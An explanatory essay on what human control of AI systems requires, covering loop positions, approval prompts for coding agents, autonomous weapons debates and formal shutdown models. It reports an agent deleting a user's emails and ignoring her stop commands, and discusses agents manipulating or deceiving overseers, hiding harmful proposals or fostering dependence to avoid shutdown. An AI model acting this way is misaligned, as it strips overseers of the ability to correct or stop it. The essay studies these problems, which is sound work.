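# Causal control and meaningful human control of AI systems

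## What "human in the loop" means and why the driver is its model

People control an AI system, in the everyday sense, when they can direct what it does, correct it and stop it. Laws and company policies often provide for someone to keep this ability, and the usual method is to give a person a button that approves an output, overrides it or switches the system off. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this oversight as including the ability to interpret, override and reverse what a system produces. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a button amounts to control. Many of them use the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean control good enough to keep a system answerable to human reasons and to keep people responsible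 for what it does, but they differ on what that requires.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. A person is in the loop when the system needs their contribution before its output takes effect, as when a bank's software cannot refuse a loan until an officer signs. A person is on the loop when the system runs without them but they can stop or change what it does, like an operator who watches a dashboard and can press a halt switch. Someone out of the loop can do neither while the system runs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

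The same person can hold several of these positions at once, so saying that there is a human in the loop means little without specifying for which decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking.

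The term "human in the loop" has several origins. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), trace "in the loop" to engineering, where it meant a person who could halt a system, and complain that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away. Mitchell and colleagues find three traditions in current usage. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises grave actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for further training. Someone who clicks "approve" for an AI agent may be doing all three.

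Nearly all the industry interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop as confidence grew. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, looked forward to the point where "we can incrementally release the human". A defence case was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

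Control also differs from oversight, though people often use the words interchangeably. Human oversight is an activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, in which the right decision may be to do nothing. The overseer needs control for an intervention to work. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two largely by timing. In their scheme, control operates before or during a system's run and aims to prevent failures, while oversight either belongs to governance or comes afterwards, and often works by detecting and repairing failures. They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm still depends on control. Whether something counts as oversight or control can also depend on what one includes in the system. An inspector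 who rejects faulty parts at the end of an automated production line oversees the line, but is also a control in the larger system that includes the inspector.

Oversight and control can each exist without much of the other. An auditor who reads last week's logs is overseeing the system but has no control over what it did that week. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), if every output needs a person's signature but that person signs as a matter of routine, they provide no oversight at all.

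### The driver model

Much of the appeal of the button comes from an analogy with driving. In the driver model, whoever can steer and brake is in control. This works very well for ordinary cars. Few drivers could explain how the engine works, and Manheim and Homewood point out that fuel injection runs too fast for a human to supervise, but the driver still controls the car. By analogy, a person who can approve, redirect or stop an AI system controls it, even if they know very little about how it works.

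A driver has more than a wheel and a brake. The driver can see the road through the windscreen and has a speedometer that measures speed better than the eye can. The driver also knows roughly what the car will do, since turning the wheel left makes it go left every time. Matthias (2004) gives this predictability a large role in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that a machine's operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator, because it specifies how the machine will behave and so lets the operator act on their own decisions. At a sensible speed the driver has time to react, and months of practice have made the reactions skilled. Being in the car also gives the driver a strong motive not to crash.

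Other supports come from outside the car. A licence shows that an examiner has watched this person drive. Traffic law makes other cars fairly predictable, and liability rules settle who pays after a collision, which gives even a careless driver a reason to take care. Once automation takes over part of the driving, it becomes harder to assign responsibility and control to the driver alone. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an experimental study of partly automated cars, notes that they may be spread across the driver, the manufacturer, regulators and government.

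Drivers rarely notice these supports because they come with the wheel, but a person can have working steering without them. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm obscures the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Although the steering worked, Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible for the loss, since the technician had neither the view nor the time to steer well.

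Leins and Kaspersen describe a case in which a person had what he needed to exercise control. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, received computer warnings of an incoming nuclear attack. He understood how such systems go wrong and correctly judged the alarm to be a malfunction. By their account, he had 30 minutes to decide and the power to override the system. They doubt that a person on the loop today would be so well equipped, partly because automated systems now decide in milliseconds. This last point applies only to some systems. A missile defence battery may leave no time to think, but a prompt that waits for a click gives people as much time as they want. If they still lack control, the cause must be something other than time pressure.

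The dispute about human control of AI is largely about such cases, in which a person still has the wheel but lacks some or all of the driver's other advantages.

### An engineer and a coding agent

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out software tasks in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose an engineer uses one on her company's systems and must approve each command before it runs. When the agent proposes to delete a folder, a prompt shows her the command, and she can answer yes or no. The command runs only if she says yes, so she is in the loop, like a driver whose wheel and brake work properly.

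She has the other advantages only in part. She has time to decide, because the prompt stays open until she answers, although her own work is held up until then. She probably has the skill to write such a command herself. But she sees only one line of text, the product of a long series of steps that agents generate, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, faster than users can meaningfully review. She may also have a weak grasp of the consequences. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the people who actively develop a system often do not understand what a change will do. Her motives conflict, because as the overseer she should be willing to refuse, but as the user she wants the job finished. She also took on the role without being tested for it.

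Thousands of people have been in roughly her position. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, its coding agent Claude Code still asked users by default to approve every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Five months later, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval, and this contrast is stronger evidence. But people can turn down a plan as a matter of taste, while there is seldom much to dislike in a single routine command. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for why, by June 2026, nearly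 half of active command-line users had given up their place in the loop by writing standing permissions broad enough, in practice, to let almost any command through.

Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans starting August 14, 2026. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, so the engineer moves from being in the loop to being, at most, on it. Engineers who approve each command are thus becoming less common in routine work. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

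### Where "meaningful human control" came from

This problem arose first in the debate over weapons. In 2013 British ministers were promising that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had held that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, drew attention to this mismatch. It argued that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. It called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, with three requirements: the human operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; the operator must take a positive action to start the attack; and there must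 be accountability for the outcome. Of these, only the positive action corresponds to the driver's use of the steering wheel.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credited Article 36 with coining it and worried that without a definition it would become an empty platitude. To show what "meaningful" excludes, they described a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time. A human has fired the weapon, they wrote, but human control over it is far from meaningful. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, also started from the premise that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or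 awareness", does not count as human control in a substantive sense.

Horowitz and Scharre also warned against setting the standard too high. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. They count this as meaningful control because the pilot is trained, knows how the weapon behaves and makes a judgement instead of reacting to a light. So the operator need not see the target directly if instruments and training can make up for it. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law goes further, arguing that the phrase always referred to the processes and rules by which people govern a weapon, not to direct physical control of it. People still disagree about whether someone must decide on each attack.

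An older worry about blame lay behind the phrase. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives, which together give them suitable control. He then supposes that the Mars vehicle can learn. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was, and steers itself using these records. When it falls into a hole this time, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route based on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility. The gap is narrower than the name suggests, because it covers only the particular thing the machine did. In a parallel case, where a lift that learns leaves an executive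 stranded, he concedes that the manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without proper warning.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that none of the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine can satisfactorily be held responsible. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He thought that requiring human approval for every strike would avoid the problem for a time, but that the military pressures favouring autonomous weapons would eventually lead militaries to remove the human.

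Even while human approval is still required, it may not close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be present and able to affect part of a system, yet lack influence over the parts that matter most morally or lack the information to use the influence they have. Holding such a person criminally responsible may be unfair, and may be hard for courts to do. If a command the engineer approved destroys the company's customer records, her name will be on the approval, but whether she controlled what happened depends on what counts as control.

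### Four views of control

On one view, control is the causal power to make a relevant difference to a system or its effects by acting, whatever else a person may need to use that power well. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under control when it responds to human moral reasons and its behaviour can be traced to a person who can answer for it. A third account focuses on the overseer, who must know enough to see when and how to intervene, have the self-control to do it, and act with the right intentions. The institutional view holds that control lies in the arrangements around the overseer: the authority, time, staffing, incentives, independent checks and liability rules that let the overseer use the available controls.

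## The view that control is causal power

The simplest of the four views is that control is just the power to affect what a system does, as a driver can with the wheel and brake. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define causal power as the "power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". What counts as sufficient depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls. For someone overseeing a program that assesses university applications, it may be enough to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Someone who can only watch a system has no causal power over it.

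### Why define control this way

One attraction of this view is that an outsider can check for causal power. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it and seeing whether the machine stops. Finding out whether the operator would notice a fault during a dull shift takes much longer, and the answer may be different on the next shift. Causal power is also easy to assign to a named person. A company can record who holds the halt switch on a given night, and anyone can check whether the record is true.

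Legislators can require causal power without first agreeing on what makes people responsible. In 1893 the United States Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver of a train "can control its speed". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the legal history of halting machines from provisions like this one to current AI law, where the switch is still the most popular image. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. Binding requirements about stopping a system are less common than the image, and appear in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed.

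Perez thinks that lawmakers rely too much on the switch, because someone must also have the authority to use it and evidence to act on. But some of Perez's own findings support the causal view. Two language models from different companies coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The models judged that deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly went unstopped for lack of legal authority to intervene, while for physical harms and AI agents the technical capacity was mostly missing. These proportions are rough, because judging from a short report what would have stopped an incident involves a lot of guesswork. Still, they suggest that with agents, the first thing to fix is often the lack of a working way to stop them.

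The best argument for the view is that richer accounts of oversight also require causal power. Sterz and colleagues list it first, then add conditions about the overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, also keeps it as a requirement. These accounts need causal power because an overseer who understands a system perfectly, strongly wants to prevent harm and has legal backing will still prevent nothing if their actions have no effect on the system.

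People in the overseer's position seem to notice when they lack this power. In an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. They also felt less knowledgeable. These results fit the idea that a person without real options is a spectator, but they concern what participants felt, which can differ from what they could have done.

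### Gates and switches

People who "can make a difference" to a process may be in very different positions, and the causal view is useful only if it can distinguish them. Baum and Laux propose a taxonomy based on what happens when the person does nothing. If the person is a gate, the process produces no effective output. If the person is a switch, the output follows by default, though they could have intervened in it or in the process itself.

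This test settles the otherwise puzzling case of someone who watches a system carefully and decides not to interfere. If the output needs their approval, they are a gate, even if they give it routinely. If it does not, their watching made no causal difference to this output, though it may still have been worthwhile because they would have stopped a bad one.

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 of one influential scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the change as one more step. Suppose the engineer with the coding agent goes to get a coffee. If the agent needs her approval, the command will still be waiting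 when she comes back, but if she had thirty seconds to veto it, it will already have run. Lengthening the window to ten hours would make her much more likely to use her veto, but it would not turn the veto into an approval, because the command would still run if she did nothing.

An absent gatekeeper therefore holds up the work, even when it is urgent and harmless, while an absent person at the switch lets everything through, including the occasional disaster. This difference matters because users of coding agents are moving from the first position to the second. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code work without approving each step but interrupt it more often. The Anthropic study it describes found that, among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly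 doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone who interrupts more may well be paying more attention than someone who approves everything, but the agent no longer waits for them.

Baum and Laux further divide the switch by when the person can use it. In the synchronous mode, someone monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous mode, someone reviews its behaviour afterwards, for example in daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how it will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, someone sets limits before the system acts and can later revise them based on how it behaved. Only synchronous intervention can change the decision at hand. A review is synchronous if it comes before the decisions take effect, however long the delay, as when a bank holds all its automated decisions until someone has reviewed the day's batch.

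In the car example, the driver who can overrule the route is a synchronous switch. Nobody can correct the emergency braking in time, but a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance has anticipatory control over it. The example doesn't include asynchronous control, but a fleet manager who reads last week's braking records and changes the settings on Monday would have it.

Because it includes the anticipatory mode, the causal view covers more than pressing a red button to stop a system. An engineer who cannot keep up with the commands an agent runs can still decide in advance which folders it may access. Baum and Laux expect this mode to remain workable for agents that act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for people to correct them while they act.

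They say that being in the right causal position is typically "necessary but not sufficient" for effective oversight, which also takes capacities, information and authority. So although their taxonomy supplies the causal view's vocabulary, they do not endorse the view.

### The commander of a weapon that chooses its own targets

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) makes bolder use of the causal view, arguing that a commander can control a weapon that decides for itself whom to attack. He is responding to Matthias and Sparrow, who had argued that such machines create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for what the machine does because nobody controls its decisions. Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a gap would be a serious problem, but he denies that the commander lacks control.

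He calls his notion "robust tracking control". Take a person *a* and an outcome *x*. Then *a* has control over whether *x* occurs if there is an order that *a* can give for which two conditionals hold:

- if *a* gave the order, *x* would occur, in all relevantly similar situations;
- if *a* did not give the order, *x* would not occur, again in all relevantly similar situations.

"Tracking" means that the outcome occurs if the order is given and does not occur otherwise, so merely raising the chance of an outcome is not enough. "Robust" means that the outcome must also follow the order when the circumstances vary a little. Himmelreich leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar. He speaks of orders because the setting is military, but any suitable action will do. He also assumes that no two commanders have overlapping powers. If a second officer would have ordered the same attack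 anyway, the attack would have happened without the first officer's order, so the second conditional would be false.

This definition follows a distinction by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains it with a car. A driver who steers right but could have steered left has regulative control, the power to make the car go a different way. Suppose instead that the steering has a hidden defect, so that the car would veer right whichever way the driver tried to turn it. The driver wants to go right and steers right, and everything works normally. Fischer holds that this driver still guides the car, which he calls guidance control, but lacks regulative control. The same would be true in a driving-school car if the instructor were ready to force a right turn.

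Fischer thinks that responsibility needs only guidance control, and the account of control as responsiveness to reasons takes up that idea. Himmelreich models his definition on regulative control, which is more demanding. The driver of the defective car fails his second conditional, since the car would go right anyway. He chooses the stricter standard deliberately, so that if commanders meet it, a defender of the responsibility gap cannot object that he weakened the meaning of "control". Regulative control also suits oversight, whether or not blame requires it. A driver with defective steering may deserve credit or blame for turning right, but could not prevent an accident by steering away from a child on the right-hand side of the road.

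In Himmelreich's easy case, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, both conditionals hold, so the commander controls whether the compound is bombed, despite not dropping the bomb personally. In the harder case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. With no communication link, the weapon finds a target and bombs it. The commander does not control whether this target is hit, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to another target, or to none. But the commander does control a wider outcome, in which the weapon goes out and bombs some target or no target. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and controlling it means controlling whether anyone is put at risk.

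The same holds if the weapon mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, or even if it attacks them knowingly, as in Sparrow's example. In both cases the commander chose to take a risk and can be asked to justify it. To show that choosing the risk is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which victim dies. Since a commander may have much better intentions than a killer, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and one of the rangers die. The leader may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for the decision.

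On this answer, the commander does not control this particular bombing. If responsibility requires control, the commander is not responsible for it either. Himmelreich accepts this conclusion and holds that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk. He thinks this preserves what people care about when they call the commander responsible, namely that someone must answer. Others could reject one of the premises instead, for instance by adopting Fischer and Ravizza's weaker standard, on which the commander does control the particular bombing.

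The argument succeeds against the claim that the commander has no control over anything that matters, but it is less successful as an account of how much control the commander has. Once deployed, a weapon will bomb either something or nothing, so controlling the wider outcome amounts to little more than controlling whether the weapon is deployed. A commander has that control whether the weapon misidentifies one target in a thousand or every second target. Himmelreich can say, and surely would, that a commander who deploys the less accurate weapon is more likely to be reckless. But recklessness depends on what the commander knew about the weapon, so the two cases differ in the commander's knowledge, not in their control. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk the commander controls.

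### Dead buttons and uninformed approval

Some failures of oversight are failures of causal power, and the causal view identifies them precisely. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or intervening in a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Himmelreich's first conditional fails in these cases because the person gives the order and the outcome does not follow. Halting an entire production line for fun, by contrast, is an unattractive option but a real one, because the line would stop.

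In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, encountered a pseudo-option while using an AI agent called OpenClaw. She had connected it to her email and told it to seek her approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation. It then set about deleting emails and continued despite her repeated commands to stop, until she ended the program on its host computer. The database describes an attempted deletion, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

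The causal view explains this incident well. By Baum and Laux's definition, Yue was never a gate, because the agent could delete emails without her approval. It had only been instructed to ask, and a system can lose an instruction. Her typed commands did not stop the agent, and she had control only once she reached the host computer. The causal view therefore implies that the software that carries out deletions should require approval, and that the stop command should act through something the agent cannot ignore. Whether an agent would interfere with such a stop mechanism is a further question, which formal models of shutdown address.

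The view also accounts well for timing. Matthias's technician steers a vehicle on Mars by delayed radio signals, so a command sent when a hole comes into view arrives too late to prevent a fall. On the causal view, the technician has lost control over that fall. A sandstorm that hides the hole does not count as a loss of control on this view, because a correct command sent early enough would have worked whether or not the technician could see.

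The causal definition has the same limit when applied to a simple stop button. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although a few were willing to help. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. By the causal definition, every rider within reach of the button could control the escalator. That is true, and it is useful to know that the button was not at fault, but the definition does not explain what went wrong.

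The engineer who approves a coding agent's commands is the clearest test of this view. If she has granted no standing permissions, she has robust tracking control over each command, because it runs if she approves it and does not run if she refuses. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder with a dull name that contains the company's only copy of its customer records, and she approves without knowing what is in it. If she had refused, the records would have survived. By Himmelreich's definition, she controlled whether the company kept the records just as fully as a saboteur who knew what was in the folder would have.

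The same problem arises over many decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. Suppose two engineers each review a thousand commands, five of which would do serious damage, and each approves 97%, as Anthropic's users do. One reads carefully, and her thirty refusals include all five dangerous commands. The other is tired and refuses thirty at random. On average she stops only 0.15 of the five, so nearly all the damage gets through. Yet both engineers have the same causal power, because for each command, approving it would have let it run and refusing it would have stopped it.

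Oversight requires the overseer's answer to depend on the facts and the outcome to depend on the answer. Himmelreich's conditionals and Baum and Laux's definitions concern only the second dependency. An inspector can therefore test causal power without asking what the overseer is thinking, but for the same reason the test cannot distinguish the careful engineer from the tired one.

A defender of the causal view can reply that this result is correct. Philosophers commonly treat control and knowledge as separate conditions of responsibility, and Himmelreich calls control at most a partial ground of responsibility. On this reply, the tired engineer has control but lacks knowledge, and calling missing knowledge a "lack of control" as well makes it harder to tell whether to repair the button or train the person. The defender can add that the engineer has the power to find out by opening the folder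 before she answers, so if she does not bother, the fault lies in how she uses her control.

The reply is consistent, and separating the two problems helps with repairs. Its second half works well for a folder, which anyone can open, but less well for a change whose effects even the system's builders could not predict. If the reply is right, having control also guarantees much less. A company that puts a working approval prompt in front of every command has given its engineers complete control in this sense, even if they approve every harmful command the agent proposes.

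## What a working off switch does and does not guarantee

Suppose the engineer's stop command always halts the coding agent and anything it has started. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what else must be true for such a switch to protect the person who holds it. Their short proof has three conditions, only one of which concerns whether the system obeys.

### A model of one shutdown request

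Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can keep going when it should stop in two ways: by steering the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or by ignoring the request and opening a new chat window. The model represents both possibilities in a chain of causes:

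D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before any request. It can influence H, the human's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response. S is whether the system has shut down (S = 0 if it has), and U is the human's utility, a number for how well things turn out for them. Some cases can have more arrows, such as when the human can pull the plug, so that H affects S directly, whatever the agent does at D₂.

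The model separates D₂ from S because an agent can comply with a request and still fail to shut down. S covers any other agents the system has created, so it is not enough for a coding agent to halt itself if it has started a second agent that nobody can stop.

### The three conditions and the proof

Carey and Everitt call the first condition obedience and define it as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that H is set to 0 from outside, so the system must shut down on request even in situations where this person would never make one. A weaker definition would require only that the system obey any request it receives. A chatbot that persuaded every user not to ask would meet that definition because it would never receive a request. Obedience closely resembles Himmelreich's first conditional, with shutdown as the outcome, and is the part of the model that corresponds to causal power.

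Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping, given the available information. In symbols, if E[U | information] < E[U if S = 0 | information], then H = 0. A vigilant person may also stop the system more often than necessary. The expectation depends on how the agent actually behaves, which may differ from what the human believes. A user who trusts a reassuring summary is therefore not vigilant if continuing after such summaries is worse on average than stopping.

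The last condition, caution, requires that stopping have non-negative expected utility, E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0, where zero is a neutral outcome. Carey and Everitt add it because an obedient agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

A system that meets all three conditions is called "shutdown instructable", and its expected utility provably cannot be negative. The proof divides situations by what the human knows. Where continuing is expected to be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, which gives the same result as stopping. Everywhere else, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping, so the result is no worse than stopping whether the system runs or is shut down needlessly. Averaged over all situations, E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0]. Caution makes the right-hand side at least zero, so E[U] ≥ 0.

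Obedience and vigilance therefore guarantee only that the human does at least as well as if the system had shut down, which is a weak guarantee if shutting down would be a disaster.

### Four overseers with the same switch

An example with invented numbers, which are not Carey and Everitt's, shows how much depends on the overseer. Suppose an agent proposes actions that are worth +1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%, like commands that usually save a few minutes but occasionally destroy something valuable. Stopping an action is worth 0, and the agent always obeys. An overseer who never stops it gets, on average per action,

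0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.

This overseer has a perfect off switch and would be better off without the system.

A second overseer knows these odds but can't tell one proposal from another. Since each proposal is worth −1.1 on average, she is vigilant only if she stops them all. This keeps her safe, but the system is useless to her because its value is then 0.

A third overseer reads each proposal and stops 80% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. She gets

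0.9 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.20 × (−20) = 0.855 − 0.4 = +0.455.

She counts as vigilant even though she misses a fifth of the harmful actions, because vigilance here means making good use of what one knows. The proposals that don't alarm her are worth about +0.52 each on average, so she has no reason to stop them given what she knows.

If she stops 5% of good actions, she needs to catch about 57% of the bad ones to break even. If she catches only 50%, stopping only the actions she suspects would give −0.145, and to be vigilant she would have to stop everything, even proposals that look fine. The tired engineer who refuses 3% of commands at random would do much worse, at −1.07. We would have to measure whether real reviewers catch more than 57% of harmful actions, because a working switch does not guarantee that they do.

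### When people depend on the system

Now suppose that people have built their work around the agent, so that stopping an action has a value of −2 instead of 0. The overseer who cannot tell proposals apart now expects −1.1 from continuing and −2 from stopping, so she no longer has a reason to stop. The expected result is negative even though the system is obedient and she is vigilant. The proof still holds, since −1.1 is better than −2, but stopping when in doubt no longer guarantees a non-negative result.

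| Overseer | Stopping is worth 0 | Stopping costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops an action | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Stops every action | 0 | −2 |
| Stops 80% of bad and 5% of good actions | +0.455 | +0.205 |
| Stops exactly the bad actions | +0.9 | +0.7 |

Dependence raises the share of bad actions an overseer must catch to produce a net benefit from about 57% to about 69%, which makes a poorly informed overseer more dangerous. The overseer who reads each proposal still produces a net benefit.

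Carey and Everitt raise the possibility that an agent might avoid shutdown by making people dependent on it, but people can also make themselves dependent. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of its Claude models. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a six-month deadline for phasing Claude out. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the department was still using Claude about a month after that deadline, including in operations against Iran. Claude was built into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence.

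Replacing Claude was slow and disruptive. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, and an official said some staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. A Pentagon memo described in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* allowed critical activities to be exempted from the order to stop using Claude "where no viable alternative exists".

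None of these reports describes Claude as resisting removal. But the delay probably makes stopping look harder than it was. Some officials stalled because they expected the two sides to settle, and Pentagon software changes are slow in any case. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

The three conditions may call for different kinds of work, though this interpretation goes beyond what Carey and Everitt claim. Engineers can achieve much of obedience by building a reliable switch. Vigilance depends on what the overseer knows. Caution depends partly on institutions, because someone has to pay for a second supplier, or keep staff in practice at doing the job by hand, even when nobody needs the fallback. It also depends on design, since stopping an agent halfway does less harm if it takes small, reversible steps.

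### Manipulating the overseer

Vigilance depends on the agent as well as the human, because what the agent does at D₁ affects what the human knows. If an agent makes its harmful proposals look just like its harmless ones, the overseer who was getting +0.455 can no longer tell them apart. Assuming again that stopping carries no penalty, she gets 0 if she realises this and stops everything, and −1.1 if she is fooled into stopping nothing. Carey and Everitt therefore require the agent to ensure vigilance with probability 1. They argue that an agent that does this and is also cautious cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information.

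Other kinds of manipulation remain possible. In the paper's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the cure and the manipulation together are better than shutting the agent down, a vigilant human need not stop it.

Ensuring vigilance also requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore consider shutdown alignment instead, in which the system shuts down whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping, given the human's information, whether or not the human asks. If the system is also cautious, nearly the same proof shows that expected utility is non-negative. But such a system could leave the human with no control. For example, the chatbot could manipulate its user and then do the opposite of whatever the user says. It would still shut down whenever it should if it had worked out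 what the user really values.

Carey and Everitt show that this chatbot benefits its user but is not under the user's control by asking what would happen if the user's wishes changed. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour would be worth −1 to the user in their model, while shutting down would be worth 0. They call a system non-obstructive if it would still do at least as well as shutting down after such changes. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

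### Why a system would leave the switch alone

Everything so far assumes that the system obeys. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible". According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the problem in 2015. In their account, a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Building such a system is thought to be difficult because a system that has been switched off usually cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.

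One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the system a compensating reward when it is told to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the request. Carey and Everitt point out that such a system may also have no incentive to keep the shutdown button working or to make sure the human is properly informed.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried another approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. The robot tries to maximise value to the human but doesn't know the value, U, of the action it is considering. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, so it is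 never worse than acting at once or switching off.

With the invented odds from earlier and no penalty for stopping, the robot's expected value is +0.9 if it waits for a perfectly informed human, −1.1 if it acts at once, and 0 if it switches off. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about its own objective.

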